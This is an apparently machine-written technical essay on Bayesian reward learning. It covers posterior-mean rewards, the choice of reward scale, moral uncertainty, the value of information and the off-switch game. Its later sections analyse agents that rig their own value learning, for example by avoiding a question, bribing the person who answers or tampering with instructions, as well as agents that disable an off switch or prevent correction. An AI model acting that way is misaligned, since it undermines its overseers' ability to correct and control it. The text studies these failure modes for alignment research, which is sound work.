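The mode did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Choi and Kim describe it as consistently better in both return and weight accuracy. With a uniform prior, however, the mean lost less in the third row, and its weights were closer to the true ones on all four problems.

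If the prior and the likelihood are both correct, no policy can do better on average than the optimal policy for the exact posterior mean, so something else must explain the results under the Gaussian prior. The experts again acted optimally while the likelihood allowed for mistakes. The sampler that estimated the mean also converged slowly, and it produced no results for problems with 576 or 1,024 features. On the smallest problem, the mean lost more with the correct prior than with the uniform one, which suggests sampling error or chance. The experiments are good evidence that the mode takes less computation to find and often works well, but they don't show that it is a better target than the mean.

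### Computing the mean

The usual way to estimate the posterior mean is to draw reward functions from the posterior and average them at each state. With N independent samples, the typical error is the posterior standard deviation divided by √N. Each step of Ramachandran and Amir's random walk requires the optimal Q-values for a new reward function, which take a lot of computation. They therefore take small steps and keep the previous best policy until another action becomes better, when a few adjustments to the policy are usually enough.

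Samples can miss rare catastrophes. Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.999 and −10,000 with probability 0.001, for a mean of about −9. A hundred independent samples have a 90% chance of containing no catastrophe, in which case the estimated mean is +1. An agent that relies on these samples will usually take the action, although it should refuse.

For some priors, R̄ has an exact formula. Lazzati and Metelli point out that a uniform prior over a cube of reward functions makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others, so they replace the cube with a set that treats all policies of interest equally. If an expert always acts optimally and always takes the same action in a given state, the mean reward over the candidates that fit her behaviour is then 1 for her action in each state she visits and 0 for any other action there, up to rescaling. In simulations on a grid,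 policies based on this reward tended to repeat her actions even after Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effects of the arrow actions. With so little prior information, R̄ reflects her actions more than her goal.

Regression can learn the mean without sampling a posterior. If a model predicts the number c for the reward of state s, its expected squared error given the evidence D is

E[ (c − R(s))² | D ] = (c − R̄(s))² + Var(R(s) | D)

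The variance doesn't depend on the prediction, so the best choice is c = R̄(s). Minimizing absolute error would instead give the median, so the model would predict +1 for the action with a 10% chance of −100.

Schwarzer and colleagues used this identity to train their reward predictor on 1,280 tasks, usually with 10,000 states per task labelled with the true reward. The distribution of training tasks acts as the prior. They proved that the predictions converge to R̄ as the number of tasks grows if the network can represent R̄, training finds the best fit, the labelled states cover the state space, and new tasks come from the same distribution.

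They also tested demonstrations in which the arm circled a point opposite the goal, so that copying them would be useless. On the reaching task, policies trained on the predicted rewards closed 93% of the initial distance on average, compared with 96% for the true rewards. With only 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states in each, the figure fell to 50%. On the task of picking up an object and placing it at the goal, the same reduction in data lowered the figure from 78% to 2%.

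A low squared error doesn't guarantee a good policy either. The pick-and-place task had a large bonus for success and smaller rewards for approaching and grasping the object. A network with limited capacity could reduce its error most by fitting the bonus, and policies trained on its predictions often failed to grasp anything. Schwarzer and colleagues responded by gradually raising the share of picking-and-placing states in training from 5% to 20%.

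### When the mean does not exist

All these methods require a finite mean, which some posteriors lack. The standard example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell curve whose tails fall off only as 1/x². Its expected absolute value is infinite, because x times 1/x² is 1/x, and the area under 1/x grows without limit. The average of a million independent draws is as widely spread as a single draw. If the posterior for one state's reward has such tails, any policy that might visit that state has no expected return, and the theorem does not apply to it.

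Preference data can produce this problem when the answers are perfectly consistent. Suppose the reward is w times a single feature, and the person always prefers the option with more of that feature. The Bradley–Terry likelihood then rises toward 1 as w grows. With a flat prior, the posterior has infinite total probability. With a Cauchy prior, the total is finite, but the posterior keeps the prior's 1/w² tail, so it has no mean. A Gaussian prior falls off fast enough to avoid both problems.

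Statisticians call such answers separable because some choice of weights predicts them all correctly. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (Ghosh, Li and Mitra, 2015) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the posterior means to exist with separable data and independent Cauchy priors. The condition is based on what the paper calls "solitary separators". The tails show why a single feature can matter so much. If fitting every answer requires two features, both weights have to grow together, and the product of two Cauchy densities falls off fast enough for the means to exist. If growing the weights in any direction contradicts at least one answer, the likelihood falls off exponentially, and the means exist under a Cauchy prior.

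Uncertainty about the world can have the same effect even if the agent knows its utility function. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, considered an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and has an unbounded utility function over everything it may perceive. He proved that, under mild technical conditions, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. The proof constructs environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so infinitely many of them each contribute at least 1 to the sum. The mean of a reward posterior can be infinite for a similar reason. If an action is worth 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, each possibility adds 1 to the mean.

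Bounding the rewards guarantees a finite mean, but the bound also affects how much an improbable catastrophe can lower it. In the example with a 10% chance of −100, if the designer had assumed that no reward could be lower than −5, and the agent had put the same 10% on −5, the action's mean would have been +0.4 and the agent would have taken it.

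## What sets the scale on which rewards are averaged?

If an agent knows its reward function, the unit of reward is arbitrary, because multiplying the reward by a positive constant scales every policy's expected return by the same factor. The unit does matter if the agent's objective includes another term that is weighed against the reward, such as the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point during training. It also matters when an agent averages several candidate reward functions, since changing the unit of one candidate can change which policy the agent chooses.

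Suppose the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equally likely. Action a is worth 1 under R₁ and 0 under R₂, and action b is worth 0 under R₁ and 0.8 under R₂. The mean rewards are 0.5 for a and 0.4 for b, so the agent should choose a. If we double R₂, b is still the best action under R₂, but its mean reward rises to 0.8, so the agent should now choose b. Multiplying R₂ by anything above 1.25 has the same effect.

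Doubling R₂ has the same effect on the choice as raising its probability from 1/2 to 2/3. In general, if candidate Rᵢ has probability pᵢ and is multiplied by cᵢ, the mean is the sum of pᵢcᵢRᵢ, so pᵢ and cᵢ affect the choice only through their product. An observer who sees the agent choose b can't tell whether the agent thinks R₂ is probable or thinks the stakes under R₂ are high.

The office robot's choice under belief B also depended on the unit of reward. The weights θ and 1 − θ sum to one, so a paperclip and a staple together are worth 1 to each of the two people who may have placed the order. If we instead measure reward in paperclips, a staple is worth 4 to the first person and 0 to the second, or 2 on average, while a paperclip is worth 1 to both. The mean rewards become 90 for the paperclips, 180 for the staples and 150 for the mixed batch. The robot should now make staples, although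 neither the probabilities nor either person's preferences have changed.

### Changes that make no difference

Adding a constant k to the reward at every step adds k(1 + γ + γ² + …) = k/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, even if each candidate reward function has its own constant. This holds only if the task lasts equally long under every policy. If the agent can end the task early, a positive constant gives it a reason to continue and a negative one gives it a reason to stop.

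The post *an extended class of utility functions* points out that, for a specific agent, the functions that lead to the same decisions go well beyond constants and multiples. Potential-based shaping is an example from reinforcement learning. The designer picks any bounded function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discounted total of these additions is

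[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

All the other terms cancel in pairs, and the agent doesn't control its starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount. If the task stops after a fixed number of steps, Φ also has to be zero in the final states. A designer can therefore shape each candidate differently before averaging without affecting the agent's choice.

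### Noise, anchors and normalization

A model of noisy choice defines a unit of reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one unit is the difference in reward at which a person picks the better option 73% of the time. Comparing these units across hypotheses about the reward assumes that people's choices are equally noisy under every hypothesis.

Suppose the robot doesn't know which of two equally likely people placed an order. One chooses a paperclip over a staple 95% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.94. The other chooses the staple 73% of the time, a difference of 1. On average, the paperclip is ahead by 0.97. But the second person may be answering in haste. If her reliability β is 1/4 instead of 1, her true difference is 4, and the staple is ahead by 0.53. The robot can't tell the two cases apart from her answers, because the likelihood depends only on the product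 of β and the reward difference. *The Missing Coefficients* also treats β as unknown, and sets the scale by fixing the sum of the weights.

Decision analysts have traditionally used gambles to set the scale. In *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (2013) worked on software that advises pregnant women about prenatal tests. Their simplified model had one disease, two tests and 22 possible outcomes. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any other outcome is the probability π at which the woman is indifferent between that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability π and the worst otherwise.

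This puts all of one woman's utilities on a single scale, but the worst outcome on a list may be much worse for one person than for another. Analysts therefore often add the decision-maker's own death, presuming that it is equally bad for everyone. In the prenatal study, 0 was the death of the pregnant woman and 1 was the birth of a healthy baby after a healthy pregnancy in which she knew throughout that no disease affected the baby. The software sorted women into groups and represented each group by the utility function with the smallest total loss in expected utility over its members. The shared scale mattered because that total adds one woman's losses to another's. The difference between the two endpoints may matter more to a woman who has tried for a child for ten years than to a woman who has not, but the scale sets it to 1 for both.

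Range normalization needs no outside anchor. For each candidate reward, it subtracts the worst attainable return and divides by the difference between the best and the worst. A simpler rule divides only by the best attainable return, which makes the result depend on where zero is. Adding 100 to the second office worker's reward for every option would otherwise be harmless, but under this rule it changes the result from a tie between paperclips and the mixed batch to a win for staples. The rule also fails if the best return is zero or negative, as when all rewards are penalties.

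### Reweighted means

Both rules multiply J(π; R) by a positive number f(R) that depends on the candidate but not on the policy. (Subtracting the worst return shifts all policies equally.) The theorem still applies:

E[ f(R)·J(π; R) ] = E[ J(π; f(R)·R) ] = J(π; E[f(R)·R])

The first step moves the factor inside the return, where it multiplies every reward. The second step applies the original theorem to the rescaled candidates, whose rewards must meet the theorem's conditions. The agent thus acts as though it were certain that the true reward was a reweighted mean of the candidates. If E[f(R)] is finite, dividing the reweighted mean by it gives an ordinary mean under a different posterior, in which each candidate's probability is proportional to f(R)·p(R | D).

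In the office example, the rewards of the three options span 54 units if θ = 0.2 and 90 if θ = 1.0. Range normalization multiplies the rewards by 1/54 and 1/90 respectively, a ratio of 5 to 3. This has the same effect as raising the probability of θ = 0.2 from 50% to 62.5%, which lowers the mean of θ to 0.5, where the mixed batch is best. The table gives the results for all four scales.

| Scale | Effective probability of θ = 0.2 | Mean θ | Best choice |
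|---|---|---|---|
| A paperclip plus a staple is worth 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 90 paperclips |
| A paperclip is worth 1 | 83% | 0.33 | 90 staples |
| Worst option 0, best option 1 | 62.5% | 0.50 | 50 of each |
| Return divided by the best return | 56% | 0.56 | 90 paperclips or 50 of each |

An agent that minimizes its expected percentage shortfall from the best attainable return also maximizes a reweighted mean, the one in the last row.

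### Boutilier's condition

Decisions based on expected expected utility depend on how each utility function is scaled. In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) therefore asked when the axioms of decision theory justify the average. He showed that it makes sense under extremum equivalence, a condition that requires all candidate utility functions to agree on which outcomes are best and worst, and on the utility of each.

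Every decision then amounts to a two-stage gamble. The first stage draws a utility function from the agent's distribution. The second replaces the actual outcome with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that is equally good under that function. Suppose two utility functions are equally likely, and an outcome is as good as a 30% chance of the best outcome under one and a 90% chance under the other. The overall chance of the best outcome is then 60%. This overall chance is the expected expected utility, and a higher chance is better under every utility function in the distribution.

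The original office scale meets the condition if we take "nothing at all" as the worst outcome and "90 of each item" as the best. These are worth 0 and 90 for every θ. Measuring in paperclips violates the condition, because 90 of each item is then worth 450 to one person and 90 to the other.

Many problems do not meet the condition as they stand. Someone who has never tasted durian may be unsure whether it is the best fruit in the shop or the worst, so her candidate reward functions disagree about the extremes. Familiar outcomes can set the scale instead. If going without fruit is worth 0 to her and a mango is worth 1, she can say that a durian may be worth 2 or −1. She is sure that she likes mangoes, so the mango can serve as a unit under both hypotheses.

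Two people can agree on which outcomes are best and worst but have different amounts at stake. Both may rank 90 of each first and nothing last, while one urgently needs supplies and the other barely uses them. Each person's preferences among gambles can satisfy all the axioms without determining how her gap between best and worst compares with the other's. Extremum equivalence assumes that the gaps are equal.

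### Comparing moral theories

Someone unsure which moral theory is correct has the same problem. Utilitarian theories judge actions by their effects on total well-being, while deontological theories judge them by rules, such as not harming people. Ecoffet and Lehman (*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, 2021) gave each theory its own reward function and a credence, the probability that the theory is correct. If the theories share a scale, the agent can maximize the credence-weighted sum of their rewards, which is R̄ again. But if one theory's rewards are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second gets undue weight, and they saw no clear way to find a common unit for theories with such different motivations.

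Their alternative is proportional say, under which a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of the numbers it assigns. In their first method, Nash voting, a sub-agent for each theory spends a limited budget on votes for or against actions, and the system weights the votes by credence. The second method, variance voting, computes the expected return Qᵢ(s, a) of each action under each theory, subtracts the average over actions, and divides by a standard deviation σᵢ.

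In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defended variance voting for theories that measure differences in value but share no unit, preferring it to Ted Lockhart's Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, a form of range normalization. If σᵢ is fixed, variance voting maximizes a reweighted mean in which theory i, with credence Cᵢ, has weight Cᵢ/σᵢ. In reinforcement learning, however, σᵢ depends on the states the agent visits and so on its policy, which means the equation for f(R) no longer applies. Ecoffet and Lehman found that σᵢ stabilized in their experiments, but they also constructed an environment in which it cannot stabilize.

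The experiments compare the methods on small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it to a track with one person. One version adds a "doomsday" action that harms a great many people.

| Theory | Divert the trolley | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Without the doomsday action, Nash voting followed whichever theory had the higher credence, however large X was, because each sub-agent had only one decision to influence and spent its whole budget on it. Variance voting diverted the trolley more readily as X grew. In another version, the agent could also push a large man onto the track, and diverting the trolley, now towards two people, was the compromise. Nash voting almost never chose it, but variance voting did when the credences were similar.

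Variance voting responds to the stakes only because σᵢ averages over many situations. With two options, dividing by the standard deviation within a single decision gives +1 and −1 whether X is 2 or 200. In the chapter *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting*, MacAskill and colleagues discuss whether to normalize within one decision or over all possible decisions.

The doomsday action exposed a weakness of variance voting. Neither theory ever favours that action, but making it available often changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Suppose X is always 10 and the agent makes only this decision. Variance voting then diverts the trolley if the credence in utilitarianism is above 50%, but adding the doomsday action raises that threshold to 77%. This is because the action's reward of −300 under utilitarianism raises that theory's standard deviation from 4.5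 to 139, while deontology's rises only from 0.5 to 4.5. Range normalization gives almost the same threshold, but adding the action did not affect Nash voting.

Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that methods which avoid comparing theories, including variance normalization, can prescribe a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the agent has any credence in. Suppose an agent finds three theories equally credible and faces three yes-or-no decisions. In each decision, "yes" is better than "no" by 1 under two theories and worse by 3 under the third, which is a different theory each time. Normalizing within each decision makes all the preferences equally strong, so "yes" wins two to one every time. But answering "yes" three times totals 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 under each theory, relative to answering "no" three times. With fixed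 positive weights on the theories, three "yes" answers would have negative weighted value, so the agent would answer "no" at least once.

### Is there a correct scale?

One response is to make the scale part of the hypothesis and put a probability distribution over it too. R and 2R recommend the same policy, but they can represent different claims about how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues call two moral theories "amplifications" of one another if they differ only in this way. In the example with actions a and b, if R₂'s multiplier is equally likely to be 1 or 2, the mean multiplier is 1.5 and the agent should choose b.

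The distribution needs a unit that doesn't depend on the hypothesis. Suppose one unit of R₂ is equally likely to be worth 4 units of R₁ or a quarter of a unit. In units of R₁, R₂'s mean multiplier is 2.125, so b is worth 0.85 and a is worth 0.5. In units of R₂, R₁'s mean multiplier is 2.125, so a is worth 1.06 and b is worth 0.4. The same uncertainty can therefore favour either a or b, depending on the unit. Both rewards have to be measured in units of a third quantity, such as the value of a mango.

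The opposing view is that such a distribution may not describe anything. A utility function, in the traditional sense, only summarizes preferences, and R and 2R summarize the same ones. Similarly, a rule against harming people doesn't determine how to trade harm off against well-being. On this view, a normalization rule can be fair or unfair, but not a correct estimate of the scale. The objection is stronger for moral theories, or for two people who share a robot, than for one person who is unsure about a single fruit. Even if the objection is right, an agent that maximizes a weighted sum still needs weights.

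Ecoffet and Lehman say that a common scale may be difficult, rather than impossible, to find. They suggest asking human experts what an agent should do under moral uncertainty and inferring the scale from the answers. Only the product of credence and scale can be inferred from such answers, so the question would have to state the credences. Suppose an expert, told to treat the two theories as equally credible, is indifferent about diverting the trolley when X = 6. Harm to five additional people under utilitarianism then counts as much as one unit of deontological wrong. An expert who is indifferent at X = 51 gives deontology ten times as much weight, and nothing in either theory shows which expert is right.

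## When is it worth learning more before acting?

Under either belief, the office robot makes 90 paperclips and expects a reward of 54. Suppose it could first ask whose order it is filling. Under belief A, it is certain that θ = 0.6, so no answer could change its choice and asking is worth nothing. Under belief B, where θ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.0, a reliable answer would let the robot make the better item in each case. This would raise its expected reward from 54 to 81, so it should be willing to give up to 27 in reward to find out.

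The value of information is the rise in expected return from receiving evidence before choosing a policy rather than after. For evidence that reveals the true reward function, it equals

E[ max over π of J(π; R) ] − max over π of E[ J(π; R) ]

The first term depends on the whole posterior, because the agent can choose a different policy for each reward function, while the second depends only on R̄, by the theorem. Their difference is the expected regret of the best policy for R̄. Two beliefs with the same mean can therefore differ in how much expected reward the agent should give up to learn more.

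### Imperfect answers

Suppose the answer is right only 75% of the time. If the robot hears "θ = 1.0", it gives that value a probability of 75%, and 90 paperclips are worth 0.25 × 18 + 0.75 × 90 = 72 in expectation. If it hears "θ = 0.2", 90 staples are worth 0.75 × 72 = 54. The two answers are equally likely, so the robot's expected reward if it asks is 63, which is 9 more than if it doesn't. The table gives the same calculation for other sources.

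| Answer is right | Choice after "θ = 1.0" | Choice after "θ = 0.2" | Expected return | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 90 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 54 | 0 |
| 65% | 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 57.4 | 3.4 |
| 75% | 90 paperclips | 90 staples | 63 | 9 |
| 100% | 90 paperclips | 90 staples | 81 | 27 |

An answer from a source that is right 55% of the time shifts the robot's belief, but never enough to change its choice. The answer's value stays at zero until the source is right more than 5/9 (about 56%) of the time.

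The value of free evidence can't be negative. To see why, let p be the probability of θ = 1.0. The three options are worth 18 + 72p, 72 − 72p and 50, and the robot gets the largest of these:

V(p) = max(18 + 72p, 72 − 72p, 50)

Each option's expected return is a straight line in p, and V(p) is the upper edge of these lines, so it is convex (it never curves downwards). Evidence replaces p with a new probability p′, and under Bayes' rule the average of p′ over the possible answers is p. By Jensen's inequality, E[V(p′)] is then at least V(p). The same argument works for any number of reward functions, because the expected return of each policy is linear in their probabilities. The result also follows more simply from the fact that the agent could always ignore the evidence and do what it would have done anyway.

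This guarantee applies to the average over possible answers, weighted by the probabilities the agent's own model assigns them. A single wrong answer from the 75% source could lead the robot to make staples for someone who doesn't value them. If the robot is wrong about the source's reliability, even the average can fall. For example, if the answers are coin tosses but the robot treats them as 75% reliable, it will make paperclips half the time and staples the other half, for an average of 45 instead of 54.

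Answers can be useful together even when each would be worthless alone. Suppose two independent sources, each right 55% of the time, both point to θ = 0.2. The probability that θ = 0.2 then rises to 60%, the expected reward from making paperclips falls to 46.9, and the mixed batch becomes the best choice. Asking both sources is worth 0.79, but asking only one is worth nothing, so an agent that values each question as though it were the last would ask neither.

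### Planning over beliefs

When evidence can arrive during a task, the agent has to plan for what it may come to believe as well as for where it may go. Let b be its current belief about the reward function. The best expected return from state s satisfies

V(s, b) = max over a of { R̄_b(s, a) + γE[ V(s′, b′) ] }

Here R̄_b is the mean reward under b, s′ is the next state, and b′ is the belief after the next observation. The immediate reward is linear in b, but the optimal value V is convex in b. This is because any plan that fixes a response to every possible observation has an expected return linear in b, and V is the maximum over such plans. After the last useful observation, b′ always equals b, and the agent needs only the best policy for R̄_b.

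Suppose the office robot will make 90 items. It first makes ten paperclips, and the person's reaction to them reveals θ. It then makes 80 of whichever item is better. The total reward is 90 if θ = 1.0 and 2 + 64 = 66 if θ = 0.2, for an average of 78. On average the plan produces 50 paperclips and 40 staples, which would be worth only 46 at the mean weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The difference of 32 comes from the covariance between each item's weight and the number the robot makes, which is 16 for each item. A robot that multiplied each item's mean weight by its average count would value this plan at 46, so it would make 90 paperclips instead, for an expected reward of 54.

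*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example that a computer can solve exactly. A child on a 4 × 3 grid doesn't know whether it should become a banker or a doctor. If banking is right, collecting money one square north gives a reward of 10. If medicine is right, collecting a stethoscope one square south gives a reward of 1. The father stands one square west and the mother two squares east, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. There are twelve locations and three possible beliefs (banker, doctor or even odds), so an ordinary learning algorithm can treat the problem as a decision process with 36 states.

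If both parents are sure to give the same, correct answer, going straight for the money gives an average reward of 4.9, asking the father first gives 5.2, and asking the mother first gives 5.0. Knowing the answer raises the average reward by 0.5, but the detour lowers it by 0.2 for the father and 0.4 for the mother.

### When every action is also a question

In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses from a set of actions and sees the reward of each action it takes. Every choice therefore brings both reward and evidence, and always taking the action with the highest posterior-mean reward can fail badly.

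Suppose action a always gives a reward of 0.5, while action b either always gives 1, with probability 0.4, or always gives 0. Trying b once reveals which is true. The mean reward for b is 0.4, so an agent that always picks the action with the higher mean takes a every time. It never sees b's reward, so its belief never changes, and it collects 50 over 100 rounds. If it tried b once and then kept the better action, it would expect 69.7. Trying b lowers the expected reward in the first round by 0.1, but the agent can use what it learns in the other 99.

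Russo and Van Roy (2013) analyse a remedy that dates from 1933 in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*. In each round, the agent draws one reward function from its posterior and takes the best action for that function. In the example, the agent has a 40% chance of trying b in each round until it first does so. Its total expected regret stays below about 0.6 however long the problem lasts, whereas the expected regret of an agent that maximizes the posterior-mean reward grows by 0.2 every round.

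Russo and Van Roy prove that, with a fixed finite set of actions, the expected regret of posterior sampling over T rounds grows no faster than the order of √(T log T). For rewards linear in d features, the bound is of order d√T ln T. In both cases, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Posterior sampling isn't optimal, however, because it explores even when the agent can no longer use what it learns. If b were still untried in the last round, the expected reward from posterior sampling would be 0.46, while the agent could get 0.5 by taking a.

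### Choosing what to ask

When people supply the evidence, each answer takes some of their time. Much of the uncertainty about the reward function may have no effect on the choice of policy, so asking about whatever is most uncertain can waste questions. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that collects food for a person and has time for only four moves. Only two routes could be optimal. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot can find the better route with two questions, about the apple and the corn, instead of four.

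Information-directed reward learning generalizes this idea. The agent draws reward functions from its posterior and finds a good policy for each. From these policies it picks the two whose difference in return is most uncertain, and asks the question expected to reveal most about that difference. After the last question, it optimizes a policy for the posterior-mean reward.

Lindner and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program rated short clips of movement according to a hidden reward function. The table shows the regret after 20 ratings.

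| How the agent chose its questions | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most informative about the reward as a whole | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Most informative about the two policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| The same, but with candidate policies updated only once | 7.6 | 12 |

The method produced better policies without needing a more accurate overall model of the reward, but each run took about 40 hours of computation, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. On a set of standard control tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons each, it learned faster on average but did worse than asking random questions in a few tasks.

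Bajgar and colleagues apply the same principle to demonstrations by choosing the state from which the expert should start. In their two-step example, the first choice brings +2 or −2 and the second +10 or −10, and the learner doesn't know which action earns which reward. An earlier method would start the demonstration where the policy's total possible loss is greatest, which is at the first state because both choices still lie ahead. With γ = 0.9 and equal chances of starting in either state, a reliable answer about the first choice lowers expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, while one about the second lowers it to 1.

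One method requests the demonstration that gives the learner the most information about whether its present action in each state is correct, nearly correct or clearly wrong. It was tested on a grid with a "jail" that the agent could never leave. An earlier method kept requesting demonstrations from the jail because the expert's actions there looked unpredictable, although they all had the same result. The new method and a variant that tried to learn the reward function itself both found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 trials. On a 10 × 10 grid with two possible starting states, the new method did better than the variant and reached zero regret by the 50th query. When the agent could start anywhere on a smaller grid, the two performed about equally well, probably because almost every state then mattered.

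Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the average number of demonstrations the method needs before the learner's regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound shows that learning will finish, but it is far too loose for planning an experiment. For a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 150 billion demonstrations.

Information in this technical sense is only a proxy for the value of information. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth either 5 or 7. The agent should take the second action either way, but if it chooses questions to reduce its uncertainty about differences in return, it might still ask which value is correct. Computing the value of information directly would avoid this wasted question, but the agent would have to find a new best policy for every possible answer to every question.

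### Waiting to be told

Sometimes the agent can't ask but expects someone to tell it the reward function later. A taxi driver without a passenger doesn't know the next destination, but can wait where many likely passengers are within easy reach. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study this situation under the name "delayed specification". The agent learns the true reward function at a random time t, which its behaviour cannot affect, and gets no evidence before then. Its expected return is the average of

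R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R̄(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗV̄(sₜ)

where V̄(s) is the average, over the reward functions, of the best return available from s. Until the message arrives, the agent collects reward according to R̄. The last term depends on how well its position lets it pursue whichever reward function turns out to be true. If the message never comes, this term disappears and maximizing R̄ is optimal again.

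The office robot could wait to learn who placed the order before starting on the paperclips. With γ = 0.9 per step, if a message is due in three steps, waiting is worth 81 × 0.9³ = 59, which is more than the 54 from starting now. If the message is due in four steps, waiting is worth 53 and the robot should start now. If the message has the same chance of arriving at every step, the robot should wait only when that chance is at least 22%.

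Planning over beliefs is PSPACE-hard in general, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Turner and colleagues show that the problem becomes much easier when the chance p is fixed, because the agent can then solve an ordinary Markov decision process with reward (1 − p)R̄(s) + pV̄(s) and discount (1 − p)γ. The first term favours doing well under the current mean reward, and the second favours keeping options open.

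Turner and colleagues used the idea to test an existing method for limiting side effects. One agent headed for a goal, while the other also received a penalty for changing its ability to pursue 20 randomly generated rewards. On the first grid, a crate stood in the way and the agent could push it irreversibly into a corner. On the second, a person paced across the agent's path. They then scored both agents as though each learned a new reward function after ten steps. Over 1,000 random reward functions, the agent with the penalty scored higher in 78% of cases on the first grid but only 49% on the second, a difference they could not explain.

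The first result supports the link between avoiding side effects and preparing for a later message, but neither agent was trained to solve the delayed problem. The formula also treats the message's arrival as fixed in advance, so it leaves out the risk that an agent might keep its options open by preventing people from correcting it.

### When the agent can steer the answer

The proof that free evidence is never harmful assumes that the new probabilities average to the old ones. This condition can fail if a designer defines the reward as whatever a person will say and the agent can influence the person's answer. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which to value. If both answers are equally likely, asking gives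 an expected reward of 2, while acting at once gives at most 1.5, so the agent should ask.

Suppose the agent can predict that the answer will be "cake". A Bayesian would already believe the answer and bake the cake. But if the agent's values change only when it hears the answer, it gives deaths a weight of one half until it asks. It expects a reward of 1 from asking and 1.5 from not asking, so it avoids the question and causes three deaths. If cakes were easier to make than deaths, the same agent would want to ask.

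Armstrong's "conservation of expected ethics" requires that no action change the expected probability that any given utility function is correct. An action can still be informative. For example, asking can move the probability of "cake" from 50% to 0% or 100%, as long as the average remains 50%.

The condition must also hold given any fact. Suppose the agent can make three of one item but only one of the other, and will find out which before it acts. It predicts that if it asks, it will hear that the item it can make only one of is the right one. Cake and death are still equally likely overall, so asking doesn't change the average probability of either. But given that cake is the item it can make three of, asking would lower the probability of "cake" from 50% to 0. The agent again expects a reward of 1 if it asks and 1.5 if it doesn't, so it has a reason not to ask.

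Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent's policy cannot change the expected reward function it ends up with. In one of their riggable examples, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Banking is worth 10 and medicine 1, and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her and gets a total of 9, although asking the father would be better under either reward function alone.

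An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a reward of 1 if it wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it earns 1 if it loses. Either way, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the expected reward function doesn't change. The program should still reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

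The stronger condition is that the learning process is "uninfluenceable", meaning that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot change, and the agent's observations only help it infer those facts. The reward posterior used so far meets this condition if the true reward function is fixed and the likelihood accounts for the agent's influence on the evidence. In that case, an agent that bribes someone to say "banker" learns nothing from the answer.

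Armstrong and colleagues suggest a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer defines the true reward as the reward people would have specified if the agent had followed some fixed default policy, or if nobody had switched it on. The agent can still tamper with the instructions it receives, but tampering doesn't change what people would have specified in that case. However, the designer must define this counterfactual in advance, and Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process that lets people revise it while the agent is running will be riggable.

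## Does uncertainty about its objective make an agent defer to people?

An uncertain agent has a reason to defer when it can learn about the reward from people's decisions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a simple case. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once and give her no chance to intervene, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch.

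A rational person lets the action go ahead if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], while the best the robot can do without her is max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is the difference:

E[ max(U, 0) ] − max( E[U], 0 )

This is the value of learning whether U is positive or negative, so, like the value of any free evidence, it can't be less than zero. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could have either sign.

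Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 or −8 with equal probability. Acting at once yields 1 on average. Waiting for a person to decide yields 5 on average, a gain of 4, because she stops the action in the bad case. A robot certain that the action was worth 1 would get 1 either way and have no reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the theorem about the mean reward doesn't apply here, because an off switch that a person presses for good reasons lets the robot learn more about its reward.

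The spread of U alone isn't enough to make the robot defer. If the action were worth +1 or +19, the standard deviation would still be 9, but she would let the action go ahead in both cases, so the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

### When the person makes mistakes

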